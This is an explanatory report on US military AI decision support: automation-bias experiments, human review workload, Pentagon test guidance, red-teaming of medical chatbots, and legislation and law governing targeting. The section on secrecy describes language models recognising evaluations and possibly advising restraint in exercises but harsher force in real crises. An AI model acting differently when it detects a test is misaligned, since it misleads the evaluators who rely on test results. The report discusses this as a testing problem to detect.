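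Other faults are hard to write rules for. A plan may send aircraft along a route the enemy has learned to expect, or destroy a bridge the commander's own troops will need two days later. Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors like those in DASH-2 take more expertise to correct than blatant ones. Fast drafting may therefore save junior officers time but create more work for the few people able to judge the drafts.

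Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action was one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces could carry out.

### A test of 9,000 people

People can trust a machine's advice too much, which is called automation bias, or reject advice from software that deserves more trust, which is called algorithm aversion. Both mistakes have contributed to deaths. Failures in the Patriot air-defence system's automated identification contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes these accidents partly to an established practice of using the automatic settings by default. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly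 identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to such advice. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which some features were partly or completely hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to decide.

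After a participant answered, a "team member" usually gave a recommendation, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described it as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They also chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

The researchers scored each person's background in AI from their knowledge (quiz questions on AI), familiarity (how much they had heard or read about it), and experience (use of AI applications and programming). The table gives the estimated chance that a person changed an answer after the AI gave advice.

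| Measure | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn read this curve as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. People with no background in AI distrust it, those with some background trust it too much, and those with the most are better at judging when to rely on it.

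The curve alone doesn't establish this, because changing an answer is often right, and people who did it more often weren't necessarily making more mistakes. The advice was right about half the time, and the participants had averaged only 53% in the practice rounds, barely better than chance. A second analysis, of people who had done badly in practice, provides stronger support. Among those with the least AI background, about half of the changes that affected accuracy were from a wrong answer to a right one, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most.

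Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

### Experiments with military personnel

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The analysis covered only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

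Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. These percentages appear to include rounds in which the advice was right, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. In an analysis of wrong advice alone, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and AI background, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

The paper reports that people rejected right advice far more often, at rates of 44% for cadets and 45% for the public. These figures are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say the analysis covers only advice that contradicted a person's first answer. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and AI advice appeared in four rounds out of nine, so they would have received it about 524 times. Only about half of that advice should have contradicted the first answer, but the published total is 516. The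 44% therefore seems to include many rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had nothing to change. Until someone recalculates the rate, the paper has little basis for concluding that cadets resist right advice as much as other people do.

The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is more convincing, but training may not be the cause. The public participants took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and West Point selects its cadets.

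A much larger study also found little sign of over-trust. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to Shereshevsky's summary in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information closed the gap.

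This study is the best evidence so far against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a machine proposes. But it measures which source people prefer, not whether they catch errors. Officers could approve fewer of the software's proposed strikes than of the analysts' and still miss every mistaken one, if they rejected only sound ones. Shereshevsky describes it as a single study with clear limitations.

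The result also seems to conflict with the 20-second checks that an officer described for Lavender. The difference in settings may explain this, since Lavender's users said they were under pressure to find more targets, while people in an experiment have no quota. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, but they also argue that if an army's procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation and may occur even if no individual is prone to automation bias.

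*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an Australian test of a tool that labels objects on a screen. Trainee officers watched videos of a person approaching friendly troops and decided whether to shoot. The videos had correct labels, incorrect labels or none. Among the first 54 trainees, labels made no significant difference, perhaps because everyone could see what the person was carrying. The researchers then darkened and blurred the videos for another 27 trainees. Correct decisions fell from 78% to 69%, but the labels still had no significant effect.

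The second group was too small to rule out a large effect. For one set of blurred videos, the researchers' model estimated that trainees would be right 87% of the time with incorrect labels and 70% of the time with none. Even this difference of nearly 18 percentage points was not statistically significant, and false labels are unlikely to improve accuracy. The safest conclusion is that people pay little attention to labels when they can see well enough to judge for themselves. Many users of decision-support systems cannot judge for themselves, because the software summarises material they have not seen.

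These experiments may also overstate how vigilant people would be in service. About half of the advice in the aircraft task was wrong, while a tool in daily use might be wrong one time in 50. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. A more accurate tool makes fewer errors, but people may miss a larger share of them.

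### When review becomes nominal

The time available for each item limits what even a sceptical reviewer can do. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that identifies 100 targets a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. Suppose five reviewers each spend six hours a day checking targets. With 50 targets to check in a day, they would have 36 minutes for each. With 100 a year, they would have about 75 hours for each, assuming 250 working days.

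| Items per day | Time for each item |
|---|---|
| 50 | 36 minutes |
| 180 | 10 minutes |
| 500 | 3 minutes 36 seconds |
| 5,000 | 22 seconds |

If opening the sources and looking at a recent image takes ten minutes per item, the team can check 180 items a day. If it approves more than that, it will approve some without time to look at the evidence.

A team that receives 500 items could glance at all of them or check 180 properly. If a glance catches 20% of errors and a proper check catches 80%, checking 180 random items catches about 29% of all errors (0.36 × 0.8), compared with 20% for glancing at everything. The unit also knows which 320 items nobody has checked and can hold them back. Commanders may dislike holding back so many items, since they would lose most of the speed they bought the software for.

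Deadlines make errors harder to catch because they discourage discussion as well as reading, and a second person is less of a safeguard if neither person raises a doubt. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes an experiment in which some flight crews had automated prompts and others had only a paper checklist. When the prompts were wrong, the crews that had them followed the incorrect cues more often and talked less with one another before deciding.

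Review is also harder when the software combines many steps into one recommendation. A recommendation such as "Strike site 12 with two missiles at 06:40" depends on what the site is, where it is, who is nearby, which weapon suits it and when aircraft can arrive. If each of the 13 steps in the Air Force's planning framework were 97% reliable, and errors were independent, only about 67% of plans would be free of errors (0.97¹³). A reviewer who sees only the final recommendation cannot tell which step went wrong. Showing the result of each step makes checking possible, but gives the reviewer more to read.

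Finally, people may lose the skills they need to check the machine's work. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, called the AI's plans "a solid starting point to build from". An officer who always starts from a machine's draft gets little practice at planning without one. None of these experiments lasted long enough to measure a loss of skill. But in Horowitz and Kahn's survey, the people who were worst at the task changed their answers most often after AI advice, so a staff that lost its skills might also rely on the software more.

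### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Giving people more information has had mixed results. In the Israeli experiments it removed the preference for human sources, but participants may not have become better at finding errors. *From Text to Trust* (2025) describes an experiment in which people predicted others' incomes and whether offenders would commit another crime. Adding an analysis written by a language model did not significantly change their accuracy, or how often they agreed with the AI when it was wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the most effective designs get users to check an output independently, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A link to the original image is therefore probably more useful than a paragraph justifying the AI's label for it.

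Showing uncertainty affects behaviour. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. This would be sensible if the descriptions were accurate, but both kinds of adviser were right equally often. Users who respond to a confidence score will make worse decisions if the score is badly calibrated, so testers have to check its calibration in the conditions of use before the system displays the score.

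Another remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's, so that they can compare the two and look more closely where they disagree. All the participants in the two aircraft studies did this. Without a comparison group that saw the advice first, the studies cannot show whether the remedy works, and people who see the machine's answer first may follow wrong advice more often than the published rates suggest. Because the practice takes time, a unit could require it only for a random tenth of items and for every strike that might kill many civilians.

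Supervisors could measure vigilance directly by planting known errors in the queue, counting how many the reviewers catch, and removing the rest before anyone acts on them. If reviewers catch 15 of 20, their catch rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 53% to 89%. If they also found 30 genuine errors in the same period, there were probably about 40 in total, and about ten got through. The estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble genuine ones, and a planted target that supervisors failed to remove could be disastrous. None of the military experiments tested this method. The arithmetic supports using it to measure vigilance, but only a trial would show whether it also keeps reviewers alert.

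The evidence for training is encouraging but indirect. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends it together with better design and procedures, based on cases from driving, aviation and air defence. The cadets' low rate of following wrong advice fits that recommendation. But on Horowitz and Kahn's curve, people with a moderate background in AI changed their answers most, so a one-hour introduction might make officers more trusting without teaching them where the software fails. Practice with a tool's actual mistakes, with immediate feedback, seems a better use of the hour, though none of these experiments compared the two.

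Rules that set a minimum review time, or require users to engage with the evidence, address workload more directly. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) argues that such safeguards may help but are unlikely to be enough, because people tend to overlook a machine's mistake when it matches their own assumptions. This is a legal scholar's opinion, not an experimental result, but a minimum review time would not help if an officer who already believes that a building is a barracks spends that time confirming it.

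The Air Force could test several of these remedies in its DASH experiments, which already bring together crews, tools and judges. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH experiment* describes software that assessed each run in real time, with and without the companies' tools, but gives no figures for the quality of the plans. In a future round, the organisers could plant faults in some of the machine's plans and randomly assign crews either to see the plans immediately or to sketch their own first.

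## How the Pentagon tests for these errors

The DASH experiments tested prototypes over a few weeks. When the US military buys a system for regular use, formal test and evaluation should establish how well it works, where it fails and whether it keeps working. In 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) published four frameworks for test and evaluation of AI, covering a model by itself, inside a larger system, with its users and in operations. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) summarises the frameworks and adds methods for government testers.

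### From the model to the field

Testers start by checking that the data is labelled correctly and that nobody has tampered with it. They then check whether it suits the mission. Accurately labelled pictures of tanks in a desert would pass the first check but fail the second if the army planned to use the software in snow. Developers usually set aside 10% to 30% of the data to test the finished model, and some of this can go to outside testers.

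The outside testers also need to know what data the model was trained on, since it may answer a question correctly only because the answer was in that data. The guidebook warns that standard contract language on "data" may not cover training data. Makers of commercial language models rarely disclose their training data, so government testers often can't rule out that it contained the test answers.

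Testers next test the model alone, for which they must choose a measure. A popular one, the F1 score, combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Software that proposes targets with 90% recall and 50% precision scores 0.64, though half of its proposals are wrong. Software with 50% recall and 90% precision gets the same score but misses half of the real targets. The guidebook advises testers to find out which error matters more to commanders and to check that the developers trained the model accordingly.

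Averages also hide rare but severe failures. Testers can fly an aircraft at a few speeds and estimate its performance at the speeds in between, because performance mostly changes smoothly. But a machine-learning model can fail on an input that differs only slightly from one it handled well. If it fails in one situation in 1,000, then 200 randomly chosen tests have only an 18% chance of including a failure. The guidebook therefore recommends adding adversarial searches, in which each result determines the next test.

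When there is no answer key, testers can use metamorphic testing, in which they change the input and check that the output changes only as it should. If they change "four trucks" to "six trucks" in a patrol report, the count in the summary should also become six. If they only replace a word with a synonym, the summary's meaning should stay the same. This could expose some hallucinations, and swapping the name of a person or village could expose some biases. But these tests would miss an error that appears in every output, such as the same invented mortar position.

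Developers then connect the model to the rest of the system. The CDAO recommends doing this in stages and testing after each one, because parts that work separately can fail when combined. For example, a model may recognise a vehicle correctly while the mapping software puts it on the wrong street.

For tests with users, the CDAO lists 13 things to examine, including workload, whether users know the system's limits and whether their trust matches its performance. It wants testers to use typical personnel, rather than engineers, contractors or "golden" crews, when judging the quality of training.

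Operational tests put the whole system into realistic missions. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for these tests of AI-enabled systems. Since no test can cover every condition, the CDAO suggests releasing a system to selected users first.

The guidebook advises testers to keep measuring performance after release and to decide in advance how large a drop requires action. The programme also has to keep test staff and equipment that it might otherwise give up. Some systems could include a monitor that passes unfamiliar inputs to a more dependable alternative, such as an analyst. If 10% of images were unfamiliar, and the software were right on 95% of the familiar ones and 40% of the unfamiliar ones, its overall accuracy would be 89.5%. A monitor that diverted 80% of the unfamiliar images, and 5% of the familiar ones by mistake, would raise accuracy on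 the remaining images to about 94%, but analysts would have to examine one image in eight.

### What is required and what is only advised

The guidebook and the frameworks are advice, so a programme manager can depart from them. The binding rules are general. Pentagon Instruction 5000.61, which the department wrote for simulations, requires developers to check models and their data and to have them accredited for a specific use. The Department of Defense guidebook also applies the instruction to AI models, but notes that no procedures for doing so existed when the guidebook came out in February 2025. Directive 3000.09 requires further reviews, but it applies to weapons.

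Hallucination gets the least attention of the three kinds of error. The guidebook doesn't discuss it. It calls the testing of generative AI "still in its infancy" and leaves the subject to future editions. A footnote on "giraffing" comes closest, describing how an image model reports giraffes that aren't there because its training pictures contained too many of them. The guidebook also refers testers to a risk profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which covers hallucination under the name "confabulation". CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced separate assessments and tools for leaders of generative AI projects.

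The guidebook tells testers to examine training data for bias and lists software that can help. It says bias against groups that the data do not identify is especially hard to detect. For instance, nobody can calculate the error rate for civil defence workers if the records don't identify them.

The guidebook covers drift much more fully. It discusses changes in the environment, enemy responses and software updates, and recommends comparing recent inputs with the training and test data. This comparison may require recording inputs and outputs that no single mission needs, so designers have to plan for it early.

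One of the department's ethical principles for AI comes closest to a general requirement to watch for drift, because it calls for testing throughout a system's life. Under the same principle, AI capabilities will have "explicit, well-defined uses", which is hard to reconcile with a general-purpose chatbot. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) describes GenAI.mil, a platform that brings generative AI to the department's personnel. It began with Google's Gemini, and the department plans to add models for use at every classification level. An officer could use such a tool to edit an email or to summarise intercepts before a strike, and testing the first use would reveal little about the second.

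### The medical chatbot exercise

In autumn 2024 the CDAO and the military health system tested language models by red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit, ran the exercise. According to the Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025), more than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, and compared three of the most popular models. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that they tested the models as summarisers of clinical notes and as a medical advice chatbot.

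Clinical summarization closely resembles military staff work. A summary written for military staff could leave out a school beside a target, just as a clinical summary could leave out a patient's allergy.

The participants reported more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, or about four each. The official announcement doesn't give the number of prompts, so readers can't calculate the rate of findings. About 40% of prompts would have produced a finding if each participant entered ten, compared with about 4% if each entered 100. Neither figure would predict the error rate in a clinic, because the participants were looking for failures. The total also combines vulnerabilities with biases, so it doesn't show how many findings were hallucinations.

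If two red teams test a system separately, evaluators can use the overlap in their findings to estimate how many flaws both teams missed. Suppose one team finds 60 flaws and the other finds 50, with 30 flaws on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so its 50 are probably about half of all the flaws. That suggests a total of about 100. The teams together found 80, so they missed about 20. If some flaws are much harder to find than others, the true total is higher.

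Fox reports in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* that the department planned to turn the findings into test datasets for evaluating future products. This is a good use of the findings because a hospital could check whether a new model repeats mistakes that clinicians have already caught. But the datasets would mostly cover the weaknesses of three models from 2024, and a newer model could avoid all of those and still make different mistakes. The department doesn't seem to have published any results from the datasets.

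### The fiscal 2026 defence act

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Pentagon to assess every major AI system using a standard framework for assessing AI models. The main provision, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), creates a team from across the department, headed by the CDAO's chief, to write the framework.

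| Deadline | Requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the assessment team | No public confirmation |
| 1 January 2027 | Name the organisations that will lead on each type of AI application | Not yet due |
| 1 June 2027 | Complete the framework | Not yet due |
| 1 January 2028 | Complete the assessment of major systems | Not yet due |

The department has to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of completing each step, but it doesn't have to tell the public. It may therefore have met the June deadline without announcing it.

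The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, documentation requirements and time periods for validating models. The time periods could help with drift if the team requires models to be revalidated periodically. The section does not mention hallucination or bias by name, although it does require compliance with ethical principles. It also sets no consequences for a system that performs badly, so the department could assess such a system, brief Congress on the results and keep using it.

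The definition of a major system excludes high-risk tools that have few users. To qualify, a system must support military operations or other department functions, be connected to an important information system and have at least 500 users a year. Maven easily meets the user threshold, with 20,000 active users in 2025, but a target-scoring tool for 60 intelligence officers would not, even if its output could lead to thousands of strikes. The team must also set assessment levels based on the risk of each use, so it could recommend close scrutiny of smaller tools, but the 2028 deadline would not apply to them.

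Intelligence agencies come under different provisions, Sections 6602 and 6603, which both amend an earlier law on the intelligence community's AI policies. According to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, those policies must now apply as far as possible to publicly available models that agencies run on classified systems. The community's chief AI officer must set testing standards in proportion to risk, covering qualities such as performance, safety and fairness. The officer must also set standards for secure computing environments where agencies can test a model before buying it.

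Section 6603 sets no deadline for the standards. It lists machine translation and the detection and recognition of objects as common uses. The list is not exhaustive, but it omits summarising and drafting reports. The standards don't bind organisations outside the intelligence community, such as Special Operations Command, where the analyst in the Chinese ship case worked. A tool like the one in that case might therefore fall under section 1533 instead.

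### Two official meanings of "bias"

In testing, bias usually means systematic error. The guidebook defines it more narrowly, as outputs that consistently favour some identifiable groups over others. This definition would cover a model that often mistakes ambulance crews for soldiers, but it does not obviously cover one that recommends too much force in every crisis.

The Trump administration uses "bias" to mean political slant. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the CDAO to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and to make objectivity a primary criterion for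 buying models. In it, he objects to ideological tuning that stops models from giving truthful answers, but does not say how to measure objectivity.

The change may already have affected the guidebook. In 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles for AI, including "equitable", which commits it to minimising unintended bias. The guidebook appeared in February 2025, a few weeks after the administration ordered agencies to end their diversity programmes. It discusses responsibility and then refers to "the other four" principles, but lists only three, omitting "equitable". Someone may have removed the principle shortly before publication, although the guidebook gives no explanation. Its glossary still lists the avoidance of unwanted bias as one of the principles.

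The two meanings of bias call for different tests. To find errors that fall on particular groups, testers measure error rates against ground truth and compare them across groups. To find political slant, they can give a model matched requests, such as one to criticise each party's tax policy, and compare the answers for length, tone and how fully they meet the request. A model could treat both parties alike and still label medics as combatants, so when a vendor reports that its product passed a bias test, the buyer needs to know which kind of bias the test measured.

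Efforts to remove ideological bias could also discourage developers from correcting bias that makes a model less accurate. A developer who adds pictures of an under-represented group to improve a model's accuracy might worry that a buyer will see this as ideological tuning. The wording of Hegseth's memo shouldn't prevent such a correction, since the correction makes the model's answers more truthful, but a cautious vendor may skip it to avoid a dispute.

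The order is clearer about hallucination than the test guidance is. Under its truth-seeking principle, models should acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A tester could score this by asking about an ambiguous cargo entry and checking whether the model admits the ambiguity. However, the order allows exceptions for national security systems, which include many of the tools the military uses. Section 6603 gives officers of the intelligence agencies no authority to make a vendor alter a model to favour a particular viewpoint.

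### Fewer testers, more versions

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge how well weapons work, independently of the services buying them. The services run most of the tests, while the office approves test plans for major programmes and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support, arguing that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Less than six months earlier, the office had issued the manual on operational tests of AI.

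The services still have their own test agencies, so the cuts did not end operational testing. But these agencies answer to the services that want the systems, and the smaller office has less time to question their results.

The CDAO has also lost many senior leaders and technical staff during the administration's workforce reductions, according to DefenseScoop, which says Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the office, was recruiting replacements. Federal News Network reports that the office now concentrates on carrying out Hegseth's AI strategy. Its chief also heads the section 1533 team, so the people responsible for spreading AI quickly will lead the assessment of whether it works. They may know the systems best, but they also have a reason to want good results.

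Hegseth has listed test and evaluation among the barriers to AI that the department will treat as "operational risks". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that a team in Michael's organisation can waive requirements that are not set by statute. The team could therefore waive the guidebook and the CDAO's frameworks, but not the assessments in section 1533, which have statutory force. Protecting those assessments from waiver may be the section's most important effect.

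Each new version of a model needs new tests, and versions may arrive faster than anyone can test them. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) describes a "30-day AI Model Parity requirement" in Hegseth's January memo, under which the newest models should reach military users within 30 days of public release. This has real advantages, because a newer model may make fewer errors and a unit that waits a year for approval has to keep using the older one.

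As a rough estimate, testing one supplier's model could require about five full-time experts. To establish with 95% confidence that a model is right at least 99% of the time on one task, testers need about 300 cases without a single error. At half an hour of expert checking per case, that takes 150 hours. Repeating this for ten tasks, with a new version every two months, would take 9,000 hours a year. Automatic scoring could reduce this considerably for tasks with fixed answers, but less so for summaries and plans.

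The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the Pentagon rely less on vendors' evaluations, run its own tests and continue them after purchase. It also proposes a shared repository of benchmarks, which would save each unit from writing its own tests.

### Secrecy and models that recognise a test

Testers have a legitimate reason for secrecy. An enemy who knew that a model missed tanks under a certain kind of netting would use it to hide their own. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that even a public request for bids can reveal what a system can't yet do. But classification also restricts the data that testers can use and share, so one unit may discover a fault that another never hears about. Outsiders see very little, and the best-known accuracy figures for Maven reached the public through a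 news report in 2024.

Language models are also hard to test because they can often distinguish a test from ordinary use. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from evaluations and real use, and asked them which were from evaluations. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for random guessing. Newer models are probably better at it.

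Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour, and it affects some errors more than others. A model that cannot read a blurred cargo entry will fail whether or not it detects the test. Advice on using force is more vulnerable, since a model could recommend restraint in what looks like an exercise and something harsher in what looks like a real crisis. Metamorphic tests can help reveal such a difference. Testers could submit the same crisis once as a tidy exercise and once in the style of a real staff message, with the usual abbreviations and typing errors, and compare the recommendations.

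## Rules and arguments for restricting reliance

Testing can measure how often a system fails, but someone still has to set rules for when officers may act on its output. The US military has had such rules for autonomous weapons since 2012, in Pentagon Directive 3000.09, but has no equivalent for decision-support systems.

The directive, last updated in January 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the Pentagon said little publicly about which weapons had gone through these reviews. That year's defence bill called for annual reports to Congress.

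An image-recognition model that often mistakes ambulances for army trucks could face the directive's senior reviews if it were part of a drone that attacks without human approval. It would not face them if it only advised an officer who approves each strike. This difference makes sense only if the officer is likely to catch the mistake, and the accounts of Lavender suggest that officers sometimes barely check.

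Extending the same reviews to every decision-support tool would be unworkable. Even a program that calculates an aircraft's range influences the use of force, and a handful of senior officials could not examine every such program each time a supplier updated it. Any extension therefore needs a way to separate dangerous uses from routine ones.

### The 2026 contest over the directive

In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth judged moving too slowly a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend. One of the strategy's flagship projects is to develop AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, for work ranging from campaign planning to executing strikes. Hegseth also told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous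 Weapons Rules*, reads this order as a sign that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints.

On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum telling the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, Liang reports. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, says his broader aim was to speed up the adoption of AI by the military and the national security agencies. No revised directive seems to have appeared by 8 December, and it is not publicly known whether the new version will cover decision support. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the current definitions because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. However good the definition of an autonomous weapon, it would not cover software that only makes recommendations.

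The House Armed Services Committee went further on the day Trump signed the memorandum, approving a defence bill for fiscal 2027 that would also make the Pentagon update the directive. Under an earlier subcommittee text, in the committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the update would cover AI systems intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including planning, target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to engage. The Pentagon would have a year to sort systems into categories by mission, human involvement and consequences, and to set requirements for each category. It would also report to Congress twice a year until the end of 2032 on which systems it had approved, restricted or suspended.

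In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change." He said that the Pentagon had used many decision-support systems to plan strikes in the war with Iran, and that the provision would bring them under some governance.

The word "intended" could exclude important cases. If the chatbot behind the report on the Chinese ship was a general-purpose office tool, its makers may never have intended it to influence a boarding operation. A rule based on actual use would cover that case, but it would have to bind the analyst and the headquarters as well as the people who buy software. Under the subcommittee text, the Pentagon need not suspend any current programme while it writes the new policy. A neighbouring section would speed up the deployment of AI models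 and require measures of how long approval and updates take, though it would also create a registry of each version's performance.

The Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18–9 on 10 June to advance its own bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The bill's AI provisions largely follow a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into the draft. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the provisions also include much of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly, who wanted to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force.

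| | House subcommittee text, May 2026 | Senate committee text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Autonomous weapons, and AI for planning, targeting and recommending attacks | Autonomous weapons and military AI |
| Human control | Pentagon to set requirements for intervention and override | Supervision, a way to stop the system, and manual control |
| Records | "Appropriate" auditability and traceability | Data and logic behind target selection |
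| Testing | In proportion to risk and consequences | Realistic conditions against opponents who adapt |
| Failures | Programme to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities | Repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |

The Senate text is stricter about what a system must be able to do, while the House text is clearer that it covers tools that only advise. Being able to stop a drone after launch is useful, but a similar control wouldn't help an officer who has received a wrong target list. The Senate's requirement to record the data and logic behind a target would help that officer more, provided the record arrives before the strike and shows evidence the officer can check.

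Both incident schemes could reveal errors that now stay inside one unit. In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, Rocco presents the repository as a way to track when AI systems break down. A near miss such as the ship report would belong in it. Few people will report their own mistakes unless the Pentagon protects those who do.

The Senate committee made the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that systems work in realistic conditions. But Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two thirds. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcome the moves in Congress but see important gaps in the protection of civilians.

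On 8 December negotiators released a compromise text, based on the bill the House had passed in July and the Senate committee's version. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) announced it without mentioning the AI provisions, so the announcement does not show whether the House rule on decision support, the Senate's requirements for human control or either incident scheme survived. Some testing provisions did survive, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a repository of test facilities and regional test hubs, both from the House subcommittee's draft. Under that draft, the Pentagon had to consider whether a hub's region offered realistic threats and environmental conditions. Congress still had to pass the compromise and the president had to sign it.

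### What the law of armed conflict requires

Commanders have legal duties that no revision of the directive can remove. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is neither civilian nor specially protected. They must also take feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not a military one. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the protocol, but its core duties also bind non-parties as customary law.

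"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Whether a commander broke the law depends on the information reasonably available at the time, so an honest and reasonable mistake is not a violation. The law restricts how people come to believe that something is a target, but it sets no maximum error rate for software.

The duty to verify rests on people, and an officer cannot meet it simply by pointing to a score of 92 that comes without supporting evidence. Relying on a system whose workings one cannot follow can still be reasonable. Pilots rely on radar without being able to reconstruct its signal processing, and commanders rely on informants whose minds they cannot read. They can reasonably do so because they know something about how reliable the radar or the informant has been in similar conditions.

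An unexplained output could contribute to verification if tests had shown that the system was accurate in the conditions of use. Without an explanation or relevant tests, the officer has no basis for giving the output weight and needs other evidence. If that evidence is available in time and nobody looks for it, it is hard to argue that the officer did everything feasible.

The protocol says that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, and it presumes that schools, homes and places of worship are not in military use. It does not give a percentage for how much doubt triggers these presumptions. When Britain ratified the protocol, it stated that the rule for persons applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment, and does not override a commander's duty to protect troops. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual, as revised in 2023, tells commanders to presume that people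 and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

If software estimates an 80% chance that a man is a militant, it is better for a lawyer to ask what else is known about him than to call the remaining 20% substantial doubt, because the figure may describe a large group of similar people. A militant and his civilian cousin may both score 80%, and an hour of observation might show which one is the militant. An officer can treat the score as a reason to check further, but not as a substitute for checking.

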